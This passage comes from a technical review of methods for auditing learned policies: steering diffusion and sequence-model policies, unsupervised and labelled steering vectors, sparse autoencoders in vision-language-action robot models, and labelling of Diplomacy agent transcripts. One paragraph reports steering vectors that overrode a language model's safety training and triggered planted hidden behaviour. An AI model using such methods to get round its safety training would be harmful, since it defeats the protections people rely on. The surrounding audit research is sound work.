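If two noise values lead to different action distributions in some state, then the noise carries information about the action. Longhini and colleagues prove this, but the condition is easy to meet, and a barely visible tremor in the steering wheel would satisfy it. They want to count only differences that have consequences. Noise can affect the next state $S'$ only through the action $A$, and information can be lost along such a chain but never gained, so

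$$I(W; S') \le I(W; A).$$

Measuring at the states therefore ignores differences in action that the physics cancels out, as it can in a robot arm with spare joints.

How much this helps depends on what counts as the state. In two of the arm tasks, the state includes the positions of every joint and the hand, so a classifier could still distinguish a raised elbow from a lowered one. The paper is also inconsistent about the classifier's inputs. The main formula uses states alone, but an appendix adds the actions, which would let the classifier recognise a code from commands that have no effect on the environment.

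### The reward and the two stages

At each step the steering policy receives

$$r_t = \lambda\big[\log q_\phi(z \mid s_{t+1}) - \log p(z)\big],$$

where $p(z)$ gives every code the same probability and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reward. With four codes and $\lambda = 1$, the reward is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ when the classifier is certain of the right code and zero when it is guessing. If it gives the right code a probability of only 0.05, the reward is −1.61. The average reward, apart from the weight, is the lower bound on mutual information that InfoGAIL also uses.

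This is the only reward during the first stage, which lasts 200 passes of training. Runs start short and gradually lengthen, so the steering policy can learn to make the codes differ for a short time before it has to sustain the difference. The second stage adds the task reward. Longhini and colleagues keep the stages separate because a strong task reward could pull the policy towards one mode before the codes have captured the others.

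They tested these choices on a task called Lift, in which a robot arm stands a peg upright after gripping it from either side. With the full method, the success rate, averaged over the two grips, was 0.99. It fell to 0.79 without the discovery stage and to 0.83 without the gradual lengthening. When the classifier and the steering policy stopped learning after the first stage while the robot's policy kept changing, it fell to 0.00, because the robot reached states the classifier had not been trained on. An auditor needs only the first stage, but should expect to repeat it whenever the developer retrains the policy.

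### What the codes found and kept

The best check on the codes comes from ANYmal, a simulated four-legged robot that can walk to any of four goals. Longhini and colleagues trained it with three random seeds, ran each result 1,024 times with the same sequence of codes, and noted which goal the robot reached. With two of the seeds, each code led to a different goal, so codes and goals matched perfectly (normalised mutual information 1.00). With the third, two codes led to the same goal and no code led to one of the others, which lowered the score to 0.87. A single training run can therefore miss a goal that the robot is able to reach.

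Extra codes can reduce this risk. In the plane with four goals, after the goals were moved by 45 degrees, four codes preserved only three of the four modes. Longhini and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which sometimes treats slightly different paths to one goal as separate modes. Eight or sixteen codes preserved all four modes when a second small network corrected the frozen policy's actions. But when reinforcement learning changed the policy's own weights, the average number of reliably reached goals fell from 3 with four codes to 2 with sixteen.

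The fine-tuning results cover Lift, ANYmal and three other robot tasks. In Reach, an arm touches a sphere after passing either side of an obstacle. In Avoid, it crosses a table of obstacles by any of 24 routes. In Kitchen, it completes three of four chores in any of 24 orders. The table compares steering the frozen policy for task reward alone with steering it under BMD. A mode counts as kept if the robot succeeds in at least 80% of its runs in that mode. All figures are averages over three seeds.

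| Task | Modes | Success before | Success, reward alone | Modes kept, reward alone | Success, BMD | Modes kept, BMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 2 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Lift | 2 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 1.7 |
| Avoid | 24 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| ANYmal | 4 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 3.7 |
| Kitchen | 24 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 2.3 |

BMD kept more modes in every task except Reach, where none were lost even without it. The benefit is clearest on ANYmal, where two more general ways of encouraging exploration, rewarding randomness and rewarding novelty, still left the robot with a single goal. On Avoid, the original policy reliably handled 20 of the 24 routes, but half of them disappeared even with BMD. Longhini and colleagues suspect that the task reward favours the shorter routes.

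BMD also failed outright in some cases. In the plane with the goals moved by 22.5 degrees, adding it to steering cut the success rate from 1.00 to 0.33. A frozen policy can do only what its network already allows, and BMD worked in that setting once further training could also change or correct the actions. On Lift, however, a version that changed the policy's weights collapsed to one grip even with BMD.

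### Skill discovery, where codes create behaviour

The reward comes from research on unsupervised skill discovery. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor et al., 2016) and *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach et al., 2018) both reward an agent for behaviour that reveals its code. Their agents usually start untrained and have no task. A car trained this way might learn to drive in circles under code 0 and park on the verge under code 1, simply because a classifier can easily tell these apart. These codes create behaviours, so a reviewer could learn nothing from them about a car that somebody else had already trained.

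BMD applies the same reward to a diffusion policy that is already trained and stays frozen. A steering policy chooses the noise that the frozen network receives, so it changes how often the robot visits each state, but it cannot produce an action that the network would not generate from any noise. Longhini and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, because the diffusion policy is fixed, the reward can only uncover existing modes and cannot change which states the policy visits.

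### Rare behaviour and missing frequencies

Every action in a steered run may be ordinary while the run as a whole is extremely unlikely. Suppose a run has 25 decisions, and at each one the steering policy picks noise only from the half that nudges the car to the right. Without steering, 25 such nudges in a row would occur about once in 34 million runs. But if a single nudge is enough to commit the car, it may pass on the right in half of all unsteered runs, and the steered run would look the same as if all 25 nudges were needed.

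A reviewer can measure how far the steering departs from the policy's ordinary noise. Let $p(w)$ be the distribution from which the policy normally draws, and add up the divergence over the decisions in a run:

$$D = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\psi(w_t \mid s_t, z)\,\Vert\,p(w)\big)\Big].$$

If the steered policy always shows a behaviour, the unsteered policy shows it in at least a fraction $e^{-D}$ of runs, given the same starting states and settings. Longhini and colleagues do not use this bound, but it follows from the principle behind their argument for measuring states. If $D$ totals 3 nats, the behaviour appears in at least about 5% of unsteered runs. In the example with 25 nudges, $D$ is $25 \ln 2 \approx 17.3$ nats, and the bound is too low to be much use to the reviewer. The behaviour could still be common, since other noise might also produce it.

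BMD draws codes uniformly, as InfoGAIL does, so how often a code appears doesn't show how often the policy behaves that way without steering. To find the real proportions, the reviewer has to run the policy with its ordinary noise and sort those runs, perhaps with the classifier. But the classifier was trained only on steered runs, and it must assign every run to some code, including runs that fit none of them.

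This indifference to frequency is also BMD's main attraction for an audit, because a compressed record tends to lose rare behaviour such as the hard-shoulder passes. BMD rewards a distinctive behaviour equally whether it is rare or common, provided that the steering policy happens to find the noise that produces it. BMD doesn't guarantee that the policy will find it, and may instead use two codes for slightly different left passes.

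### Abstract actions inside a sequence model

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, steer a network's internal activations instead of noise. Their policy is an autoregressive model, which predicts the next action from everything that came before, much as a language model predicts the next word. They trained it on records of agents that visited coloured squares in a set order, in a grid world and in a simulation of a four-legged robot called the ant. The records contained observations and actions but no label for the colour an agent was heading for.

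Even so, the model's activations came to hold information about the current destination. For each destination, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a matrix $U$ that alters the activation vector $e_t$ halfway through the network:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + U e_t.$$

Switching these matrices on in the right order made the frozen model complete sequences of destinations that were longer than those in training and in new orders. This first experiment used labels for the destinations.

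To do without labels, they added a second network, the metacontroller. Its encoder reads the activations from a whole recorded run, including the part still to come, and proposes a candidate code $\tilde z_t$ of eight numbers at every step. A switch $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 decides how much of the candidate to accept:

$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\, z_{t-1}.$$

When the switch is near 0, the old code stays in force, and when it is near 1, the new one takes over. A decoder turns the code into a matrix $U$, and the frozen model, altered by that matrix, predicts the next action. Training minimises

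$$\sum_t \Big[-\log p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\tilde z_t)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0, I)\big)\Big],$$

where $o$ stands for the observations and $q(\tilde z_t)$ is the encoder's distribution over candidates. As in MOHBA's objective, the first term rewards accurate prediction and the second penalises information in the code.

No part of the objective requires the switch to take values near 0 or 1, but in the runs that Kobayashi and colleagues plot, it stayed near 0 and jumped to 1 when the agent changed destination. This depended on freezing the model. When they trained the model and the metacontroller together, the switch usually fired once at the beginning and never again, so the codes no longer divided a run into parts. With the frozen model, reinforcement learning that chose among codes also solved tasks whose only reward came at the end of a long sequence,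 while ordinary fine-tuning of the actions did not solve them within a million attempts.

Unlike BMD, the metacontroller can take a recorded run as input, so a reviewer could count how often each kind of code occurs. The reviewer would first have to group the codes, because they are continuous vectors. The runs should also come from the agent under review, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues trained the metacontroller on runs by the experts that their model had learned to imitate.

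### Injecting a code at the wrong moment

To find out what the codes do, Kobayashi and colleagues let the ant move under randomly drawn codes and saved those that were active when it reached a particular colour. They then injected a saved code into runs with different layouts. They injected one code, which they describe as "go to blue", at step 30, sometimes when the ant was already heading elsewhere. The ant reached the intended destination in 36% of runs with an injected code and in 23% without one.

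A harder test used a transition that never occurred in training, from object 0 directly to object 1. The ant made this move in 10% of runs without intervention and in 24% when the experimenters injected the code for object 1 after the ant had reached object 0. The injected codes came from runs in which the ant went to object 1 first, so they also worked at a new point in the sequence.

Both rises are evidence that the codes influence what the ant does, even outside the situations they came from. But a reviewer who read "go to blue" in an audit summary would expect a success rate above 36%. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the codes are noisy because they were drawn at random, and that the training data contained hardly any examples of turning back. They do not report how many runs the percentages are based on. An audit summary could reasonably print the success rate next to the label,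 along with the rate without any injected code.

The untrained transition also shows that steering can produce behaviour absent from an agent's record. Compression could not have found a code for this move, because the training data did not contain it. The 10% baseline shows that the model could already make the move without steering. An auditor may well want to know about such capabilities, but the summary should list them separately from what the agent usually does.

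Kobayashi and colleagues hope to apply metacontrollers to language models as an alternative to sparse autoencoders, whose features researchers also use to steer robot policies. Sparse autoencoders treat each moment separately. A metacontroller learns to improve predictions by intervening, and it can hold one intervention for many steps. Metacontrollers may therefore be better for steering, but they have so far been tested only on small models in two simple worlds, so Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution about the results.

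### Steering vectors found without labels

Researchers had already tried a simpler form of the idea on language models. They add a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, to a model's activations while it writes. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, learn such vectors without examples of the behaviour they are looking for. They add a vector at an early layer and train it to change the activations in later layers as much as possible. Needing only one prompt, they found vectors that overrode a model's safety training, triggered hidden behaviour planted in a model, and brought out abilities that the model did not normally show.

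Each vector works as a code, and the frozen language model is its decoder. There is no encoder, so nothing assigns recorded conversations to the vectors or counts how many belong to each. A person has to name each vector after reading what the model writes under it.

BMD's steering policy picks noise of a kind that the diffusion policy receives anyway, whereas an added vector may push the activations to values that no prompt would produce. If it does, the resulting text is weak evidence of how the model behaves in use. This matters less when a reviewer is searching for dangerous abilities than when the aim is to describe normal behaviour.

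The other weakness is that Mack and Turner's method measures change in activations, which can change a great deal without changing the text in any way that matters. Longhini and colleagues instead measure change in the states that a robot reaches. A follow-up post from 2024, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, describes starting with a vector that made a language model write program code, then generating hundreds of others at right angles to it and to one another that had much the same effect. An audit that counted each direction as a separate mode would list one behaviour more than 800 times. Grouping vectors by the text they produce would avoid this.

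### How reliable steering vectors are

Most studies of reliability concern vectors made with labels. The usual recipe, contrastive activation addition, takes a set of questions, each with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that does not. It averages the difference in activations,

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i, y_i^+) - h(x_i, y_i^-)\big],$$

where $h$ is the activation vector for question $x_i$ with the answer $y_i^+$ or $y_i^-$, and adds a multiple of $v$ while the model answers new questions. Labels ought to make steering easier, since they tell the method what to look for.

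Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. On average, the vectors moved the model in the intended direction, but they made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour.

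More data would probably not make steering vectors more reliable. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that about 150 examples are enough to determine a vector's direction for most behaviours, and the experiments used 250. He attributes the unreliability to the assumption that one direction can represent the behaviour. If the activation differences for individual questions point in many directions, their average is stable but fits few of them. The experiments support this explanation, since vectors worked better when the individual differences agreed with the average, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed well-separated groups along the average direction.

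Braun and colleagues also made vectors from the same questions using seven prompt styles. The vectors' directions often differed widely, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they steered about equally well. So even with labels, a vector's direction does not reliably indicate which behaviour it produces.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, examined six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with up to 14 billion parameters, on 38 datasets. They divided the squared length of the steering vector by the spread of the activations within each kind of answer:

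$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

where $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariance matrices for the two kinds. This signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the model responded to steering, and the correlation hardly fell when they controlled for the dataset or the layer. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio was high when the vector lay close to that direction, which fits Braun's explanation.

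A reviewer can compute the ratio before steering anything, so it is an easy way to discard vectors that are unlikely to work. It still leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained, since $0.76^2 \approx 0.58$. Bhattarai and Alhanai add that the relationship may not be causal and that they tested only multiple-choice questions. Neither study directly shows how vectors learned without labels would perform. The ratio cannot be calculated in this form for such vectors because they have no two sets of answers to compare.

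Reliability also means that a vector's effect comes from changing the behaviour it is labelled with. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, point out that a vector could change a model's answers just by disrupting the model. They compared a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from flattering users with 960 control directions, 320 each of three kinds. They set the strength of each so that it disturbed the model's answers to unrelated prompts by the same amount, and they preregistered their main tests.

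The vector shifted the model's preference for the intended answer by 4.23 on average. None of the 320 purely random directions matched this, although 5% of them exceeded 2.35. None of the 320 directions drawn from the main axes of variation in the activations matched it either. For the last set of controls, Luo and colleagues randomly swapped the positive and negative answers within each pair and rebuilt the vector. Four of these controls produced a larger shift than the real vector, so it failed the strict threshold they had set.

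Luo and colleagues then found that this last comparison was less clear than it looked. A quarter of the rebuilt vectors still pointed largely in the original direction, with a cosine above 0.5, and the four that beat the original all had cosines above 0.80, so they were partial copies of the vector they were supposed to test. The team kept the negative verdict but recommended reporting how closely such controls resemble the original.

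The vector also failed against all three kinds of control in a further test, on the questions where steering worked worst. On about one question in twenty, it clearly moved the model in the wrong direction. A vector that makes a model continue English text in French passed the whole set of tests in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so the tests can be passed. A vector against toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

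The same kind of control would be useful for behaviour codes. If the "go to blue" code raises the ant's success rate from 23% to 36%, a reviewer should also know how often the ant reaches blue under random codes that change its activations by the same amount.

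## Sparse features in robot policies that take images and instructions

Steering also matters for robots, because many newer robot policies contain a language model. A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives camera images, a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and usually the arm's current position, and outputs movements. In 2026 several research groups searched these models for readable features, mostly with sparse autoencoders, and tried to change a robot's behaviour by changing the features.

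### From images and words to movement

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two common designs for these models. In OpenVLA, an image encoder turns each picture into tokens in the same format as the words of the instruction. A language model takes both as input and generates an action one token at a time, as it would generate text. Each action consists of seven tokens, and each token selects one of 256 values for one part of the movement.

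The other design, used in a model called π0.5, combines a backbone named PaliGemma, which processes the images, the instruction and the arm's position, with a smaller network called the action expert. The action expert uses the backbone's activations to produce movements by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. In the experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026), it produces a plan for the next 50 time steps in ten rounds of refinement. The robot carries out the first five steps, and the model then produces a new plan from new images.

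The earlier methods don't fit such a policy well. If each run gets one code, as in MOHBA, the codes would probably just reflect the instructions, which a reviewer already knows, since turning on a stove looks very different from moving a bowl. The input is also much larger. π0.5 turns one camera image into 256 tokens of 2,048 numbers each, whereas a whole state in the hide-and-seek game had about 100 numbers. One run can also contain many sub-behaviours. In a recording that Swann and colleagues analysed, a robot moves eight bottles in turn, approaching, gripping, carrying and releasing each one.

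Sparse autoencoders avoid some of these problems because they describe the policy's activations at a single moment, after the network has combined the images with the instruction.

### Training the autoencoder and naming its features

For π0.5, Swann and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Feed recorded observations to the frozen policy and save the activations of one layer at every time step. They used 1,693 recordings of 40 tabletop tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and 2,000 recordings with 1,545 different instructions from DROID, a collection made with real robot arms.
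2. Average the activations over all tokens, which leaves one vector $x$ per time step, with 2,048 numbers for a backbone layer.
3. Normalise $x$ and train an encoder and decoder to rebuild it from a few active features. The encoder keeps the 100 largest values and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_e \tilde x)\big), \qquad \hat{\tilde x} = W_d z,$$

where $\tilde x$ is the normalised vector.

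4. Apply an extra loss term, like that of Gerasimov and colleagues, to features that have not fired for 500 training steps.

The list has 2,048 features, which is no more than the number of values in the activation vector. Swann and colleagues tried longer lists, but many more features died.

To name a feature, they plot its value over a run next to the video, find the ten runs where it peaks highest, and look for an event those runs share. Of 120 randomly chosen features from the two models, they matched 95 (79%) to a recognisable event or visual state. One feature in the LIBERO version of π0.5 fires when the gripper is above the object it is about to pick up. Another fires while the arm carries the object, and more strongly as it nears the destination.

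They also trained seven autoencoders from different random seeds, and the strongest features of one run reappeared in the others with similar timing. This is encouraging after the poor results on language models, but it covers only the most prominent features, and Paulo and Belrose found the least agreement among rarer ones.

### General and memorised features

A nameable feature may still belong to one recording. Swann and colleagues call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event in many different runs, and memorised if it responds to a particular run, scene or narrow version of a task. They labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset and trained a classifier to sort the rest, using four statistics: the share of runs in which the feature fires (coverage $c$), how often it switches on in those runs ($\bar o$), its average peak value ($\bar a$), and how long it stays on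 as a fraction of the run ($\bar\ell$). For LIBERO the result was

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma\big(-4.20 + 1.89\,\bar o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,\bar a - 0.36\,\bar\ell\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

| Model and dataset | Layers | Features | General | Share general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 4 | 7,175 | 188 | 2.6% |
| π0.5, DROID | 4 | 6,649 | 719 | 10.8% |
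| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 5 | 9,389 | 42 | 0.4% |

Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied training data produce more general features. That is plausible, but the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because LIBERO and DROID have separate classifiers. If a feature fires weakly and briefly, once in every run, the LIBERO formula gives it a probability of being general of about 0.37, so it counts as memorised. The DROID formula gives the same feature about 0.79. The OpenVLA row has a different problem, because the preprint describes LIBERO-Goal as matching the model's fine-tuning data but names a version fine-tuned on another part of LIBERO.

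Swann and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier misses some general features. One fires at the start of 73% of LIBERO runs, whatever the task, apparently because the arm is in its home position. Another fires in 116 of the 135 DROID runs whose instructions mention a lid. Swann and colleagues describe it as a feature for grasping lids, but it stays active for about 99% of a run, so it might be better described as a feature for tasks that involve a lid.

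### Steering with one feature

Even a well-named feature can track something the policy doesn't use. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five vision-language-action models (VLAs) and one policy without language in more than 420,000 runs. In every VLA, a simple classifier applied to the late layers identified the kind of instruction the model had received with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs.

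The instruction mattered more when the scene didn't make the goal clear. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8% on a visually ambiguous set of tasks, and from 91.0% to 31.6% on a set with clearer visual cues. Policies that navigate through buildings may differ in this respect from those that control robot arms. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Oliveira Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) found that four navigation policies were sensitive to images, instructions and remembered images.

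Intervention is therefore necessary. Swann and colleagues steer the policy by adding a feature's decoder vector to the activations of every token. When they added the vector for lining up above an object in three LIBERO tasks, the arm approached the object and hovered without picking it up. When they added the vector for carrying, also in three tasks, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one run pushing a basket out of the way. Both results fit the features' names. However, Swann and colleagues don't report how many runs they tried or whether random directions of the same strength could also make the arm hover. They also found many features with clear meanings that had little or unpredictable effect when used for steering.

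These tests took place in simulation. According to Grant and colleagues, Swann and colleagues later ran an experiment on a real robot arm, in which features changed which object π0.5 chose when it had no instruction.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) suppress features instead of adding them. They multiply a feature's current value by a factor, which can be zero, and add only the resulting change to the activations. They choose features whose values spike, rise or fall at important moments in a task. On OpenVLA, suppressing single features chosen this way lowered the success rate. On π0.5, single-feature edits to the backbone had hardly any effect, but edits to the action expert made the policy collapse with almost any score-based method of choosing features.

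Grant and colleagues had similar results when they removed one feature at a time. Depending on the model, removal had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations. But in most layers of π0.5's action expert, it lowered the success rate by at least 50 percentage points in at least 40% of feature-task combinations. Neither outcome reveals much about what a feature means. If removal has no effect, other features may carry the same information, and if the robot stops working, the feature could have represented almost anything the robot needs.

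### Rebuilding the activations

A better test of whether the features contain the behaviour is to replace the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the robot act. Jin and colleagues did this with autoencoders that use about 64 active features per token. π0.5 succeeded in at least 95% of its runs at every layer tested, about as often as without the replacement. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68% to nearly zero at three of the four layers and to 34.8% at the last.

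A low reconstruction error did not ensure that the robot could do its task. At OpenVLA's layer 16, the autoencoder explained 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but the robot never succeeded. Jin and colleagues explain that small errors can push one of the seven action tokens into a different bin, and that the mistakes compound as the robot moves. Many failed runs ended with the arm standing still.

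Averaging over tokens can cause similar problems. Grant and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations averaged over the tokens that represent future actions and compared them with autoencoders that treat each token separately.

| Model | Success, separate tokens | Success, averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
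| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |

On OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA with continuous actions, the damage disappeared when the part of the activations that the autoencoder had missed was kept. This may be the right way to steer a robot safely, but it is too lenient as a test of the features, because the missed part could be what produces the behaviour. The features of Swann and colleagues also come from averaged activations, though mostly of image tokens. Adding one feature to the original activations doesn't show that the whole set could replace those activations.

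The success rates after replacement are still scores, so they would not show whether a policy had lost one of its modes. A reviewer would have to compare the policy's paths before and after replacement.

Replaying complete activations can reproduce a robot arm's path. Grant and colleagues recorded the activations of π0.5's action expert during one task, then gave the model a different task in a different scene and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones. In 99.6% of comparisons that were not close to a tie, the arm's actions were more like those of the recorded task than those of the new one. The effect was weaker in some other models, with 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA.

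They conclude that the policies store movements as positions in space rather than as a concept of the task. They moved an object by 10 to 15 centimetres in front of a real arm and replayed activations recorded before the move. The arm reached for the object's old position in all 50 trials. But in π0.5 the replay overwrites the last two of 18 layers, so hardly any of the network is left to respond to the new scene, and the intervention comes close to replaying recorded commands. Without it, the same arm reached for the object's new position. The result may reflect the intervention more than how the policy normally chooses where to move.

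The recording is also far too large to serve as a code. It contains 102,400 numbers each time the robot plans (2 layers × 50 action tokens × 1,024 numbers per token). A single feature is small enough to review, but it hasn't been shown to regenerate a complete task; hovering above a bowl, for example, is only part of picking it up.

### Steering with labels

Buurmeijer and colleagues come closest to switching between behavioural modes, but they don't use a sparse autoencoder. They start from a property that somebody has chosen and labelled, such as whether the robot grips a mug by the handle. A linear "observer" learns to predict the property from a layer's activations, averaged over tokens:

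$$\hat\xi = W^\top x + b.$$

If the prediction is below the desired minimum $\xi_{\min}$, a controller adds

$$u = (\xi_{\min} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert^2}$$

to every token. This is the smallest change that moves the prediction exactly to the minimum. If the prediction is already in the desired range, the controller does nothing.

The team tested the method with π0.5 in simulation and on a real arm. The table shows how often the robot behaved as the team preferred without intervention, with a more explicit instruction, and with the controller. The wine-bottle test used 100 simulated runs per method, and each of the others used 50 runs on the real arm.

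| Preferred behaviour | Unsteered | Instruction | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip wine bottle at the base | 28% | 40% | 73% |
| Grip coffee mug by the handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Choose banana, not fork, for the blender | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Choose glass, not plastic, for the oven | 48% | 62% | 100% |

The robot picked up the mug under every method, so the controller changed only how the robot did it. Gripping the handle and gripping the rim are different modes of one policy. Another comparison used a method from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which finds internal directions related to words for properties such as speed. That method raised handle grips to only 38% and lowered base grips on the wine bottle to 3%.

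The observer's drawback for an audit is that the reviewer needs to know about the rim grip before looking for it. The observer can help check for a suspected behaviour, but it can't be used to list the policy's behaviours.

*SteerAct*, by contrast, needs only a label for success or failure. In this method, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SteerAct*, use 24 labelled runs per task to select one feature from a sparse autoencoder. They look at the order in which its values rise and fall. For example, the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and the values 1, 9, 3 have the same pattern, because in both the first is lowest and the second highest. The frequencies of such patterns, with a few other statistics, give 18 numbers per run. The method then picks the feature with the largest value of

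$$2\,\bar d_{SF} - \bar d_{SS} - \bar d_{FF},$$

where $\bar d_{SF}$ is the average distance between successful and failed runs on these numbers, and the other terms are the average distances within each group.

During a new run, the method raises or lowers the feature once the feature's recent history looks more like the failures than the successes. Zhou and colleagues tested the method with π0.5 and another robot model, Fast-WAM, on 18 simulated tasks and on a real robot. The success rate rose by about 10% relative to the unsteered models, so a rate of 50% would become 55%.

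With thousands of candidates and only 24 runs, some features will separate successes from failures by luck, so the improvement on new runs is better evidence than the separation itself. But that improvement doesn't make the feature interpretable, because the method never has to identify what the robot does differently, and several kinds of failure can share the same label. A reviewer would still have to watch the runs to name the fault.

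### From thousands of features to a short list

One layer of π0.5 has about 2,000 features. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 autoencoders across their models and reduced the features to 79 named concepts of motion, objects and space, but they supplied the concepts themselves and looked for features that responded to each. Swann and colleagues' classifier leaves 32 general features in one backbone layer, few enough for a person to review in an afternoon. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) extends their statistics to sort the live features of several robot models into classes. These classes describe how a feature fires, so two features in the same class may relate to different behaviours.

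Jin and colleagues come closest to a short list, which they build from the robot's movements, using the features only afterwards. They first reduce the path of the robot's hand to the fewest points that, joined by straight lines, stay within a set distance of the original path. Then they group these points within each task by the camera images, the state of the arm and gripper, and how far the run has progressed. A model that reads images also gives each of the OpenVLA groups a short description, such as an approach, contact or release phase.

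These events do well on the three demands because they are small, readable and at least partly regenerable. The points are enough to redraw the path of the hand, but they omit anything that leaves the path unchanged, such as an object slipping in the gripper. The events also describe the stages of a task rather than alternative ways of doing it. Jin and colleagues discard any group that appears in fewer than half of a task's runs. Applied to the 1,000 runs of the simulated car, this rule would keep the manoeuvres in the 700 left passes and drop those found only in the 300 right passes.

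No published work appears to group a VLA's sparse features into a short list of behavioural modes, although researchers do group features of text transcripts from language agents. The general features are a poor starting point for finding modes. Four that Swann and colleagues highlight in LIBERO fire in more than 99% of runs, so knowing whether one of them fired gives at most 0.08 bits of information about a run. A feature that fired once in each of the car's right passes, and never in the left ones, would have a coverage of 30%. If it fired weakly and briefly, the LIBERO formula would give it a probability of about 0.15 and classify it as memorised. A reviewer could instead look for features that fire in some runs but not in others that began with the same instruction and nearly the same scene, and then steer with them to see whether the robot changes how it does the task.

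## Codes and descriptions drawn from language-agent transcripts

Researchers have grouped sparse features into short lists for agents that work through text. A language-model agent produces a transcript of its reasoning, its messages, the commands it sends to software tools and the replies it receives. A person can read any line of a transcript, unlike a robot policy's activations, but few people could read thousands of transcripts. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes transcripts as long, free-form and often messy, and adds that researchers do not yet share a vocabulary for what agents do in them.

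### Why an autoencoder struggles with transcripts

MOHBA, the autoencoder for groups of agents, was trained on runs of the hill game that lasted 50 time steps, where every action was a movement in a plane. The main study below uses the board game Diplomacy, where the transcript of one game has about 50,000 tokens and the agent can write any message at any point.

Agents can also word the same act in different ways. "I propose a formal pact" and "let's stay out of each other's way" may be the same offer. But a decoder like MOHBA's has to predict the recorded action exactly, which here means every word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the decision to offer peace accounts for 0.7 nats of a message's uncertainty and the wording accounts for 100. A code that stores information about the wording can then reduce the error far more than one that stores the offer, so training would favour codes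 for style. A decoder that writes fluent messages may also ignore the code, as in posterior collapse, because it can predict many of the words from the preceding text.

Researchers give the transcript to a second model, which replaces the text with labels. Two wordings of the same offer can then get the same label. Most of these methods have no decoder, which is a drawback.

### Sparse features as labels for text

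Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, labelled the transcripts of a language-model agent (Qwen3-235B-A22B) that was learning to play Diplomacy. In this game, seven players each control a European power, negotiate by message and order their armies and fleets to move. During training, the agent earned 1 point for each supply centre (a scoring territory) it gained and 0.02 points for each message it sent in the movement phases, along with other rewards and penalties.

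The researchers collected 6,400 games from two training runs, one in which the agent improved and one in which it did not. Each run had 25 steps of 128 games. For most of the analysis, they used 900 games from the successful run to study how the agent's behaviour changed.

To get labels, they had another model, Gemma 3 27B, read the transcripts in overlapping chunks of 1,024 tokens. A ready-made sparse autoencoder for Gemma, with about 262,000 features, rewrote its activations at every token. The rest of the procedure cuts this list down:

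1. Keep only the features that fire on text written by the agent, leaving out the instructions and the game's replies.
2. Summarise each feature's activity over a game in four ways: whether it fired at all, and its maximum, mean and sum.
3. Correlate each summary with the training step, using two kinds of correlation. This gives eight scores per feature.
4. Have a language model read passages where a high-scoring feature fires, describe what they share, and rate from 1 to 5 how much the feature reveals about the agent's behaviour.
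5. Drop features rated below 3 and have a language model group the rest by similar meaning into "meta-features".

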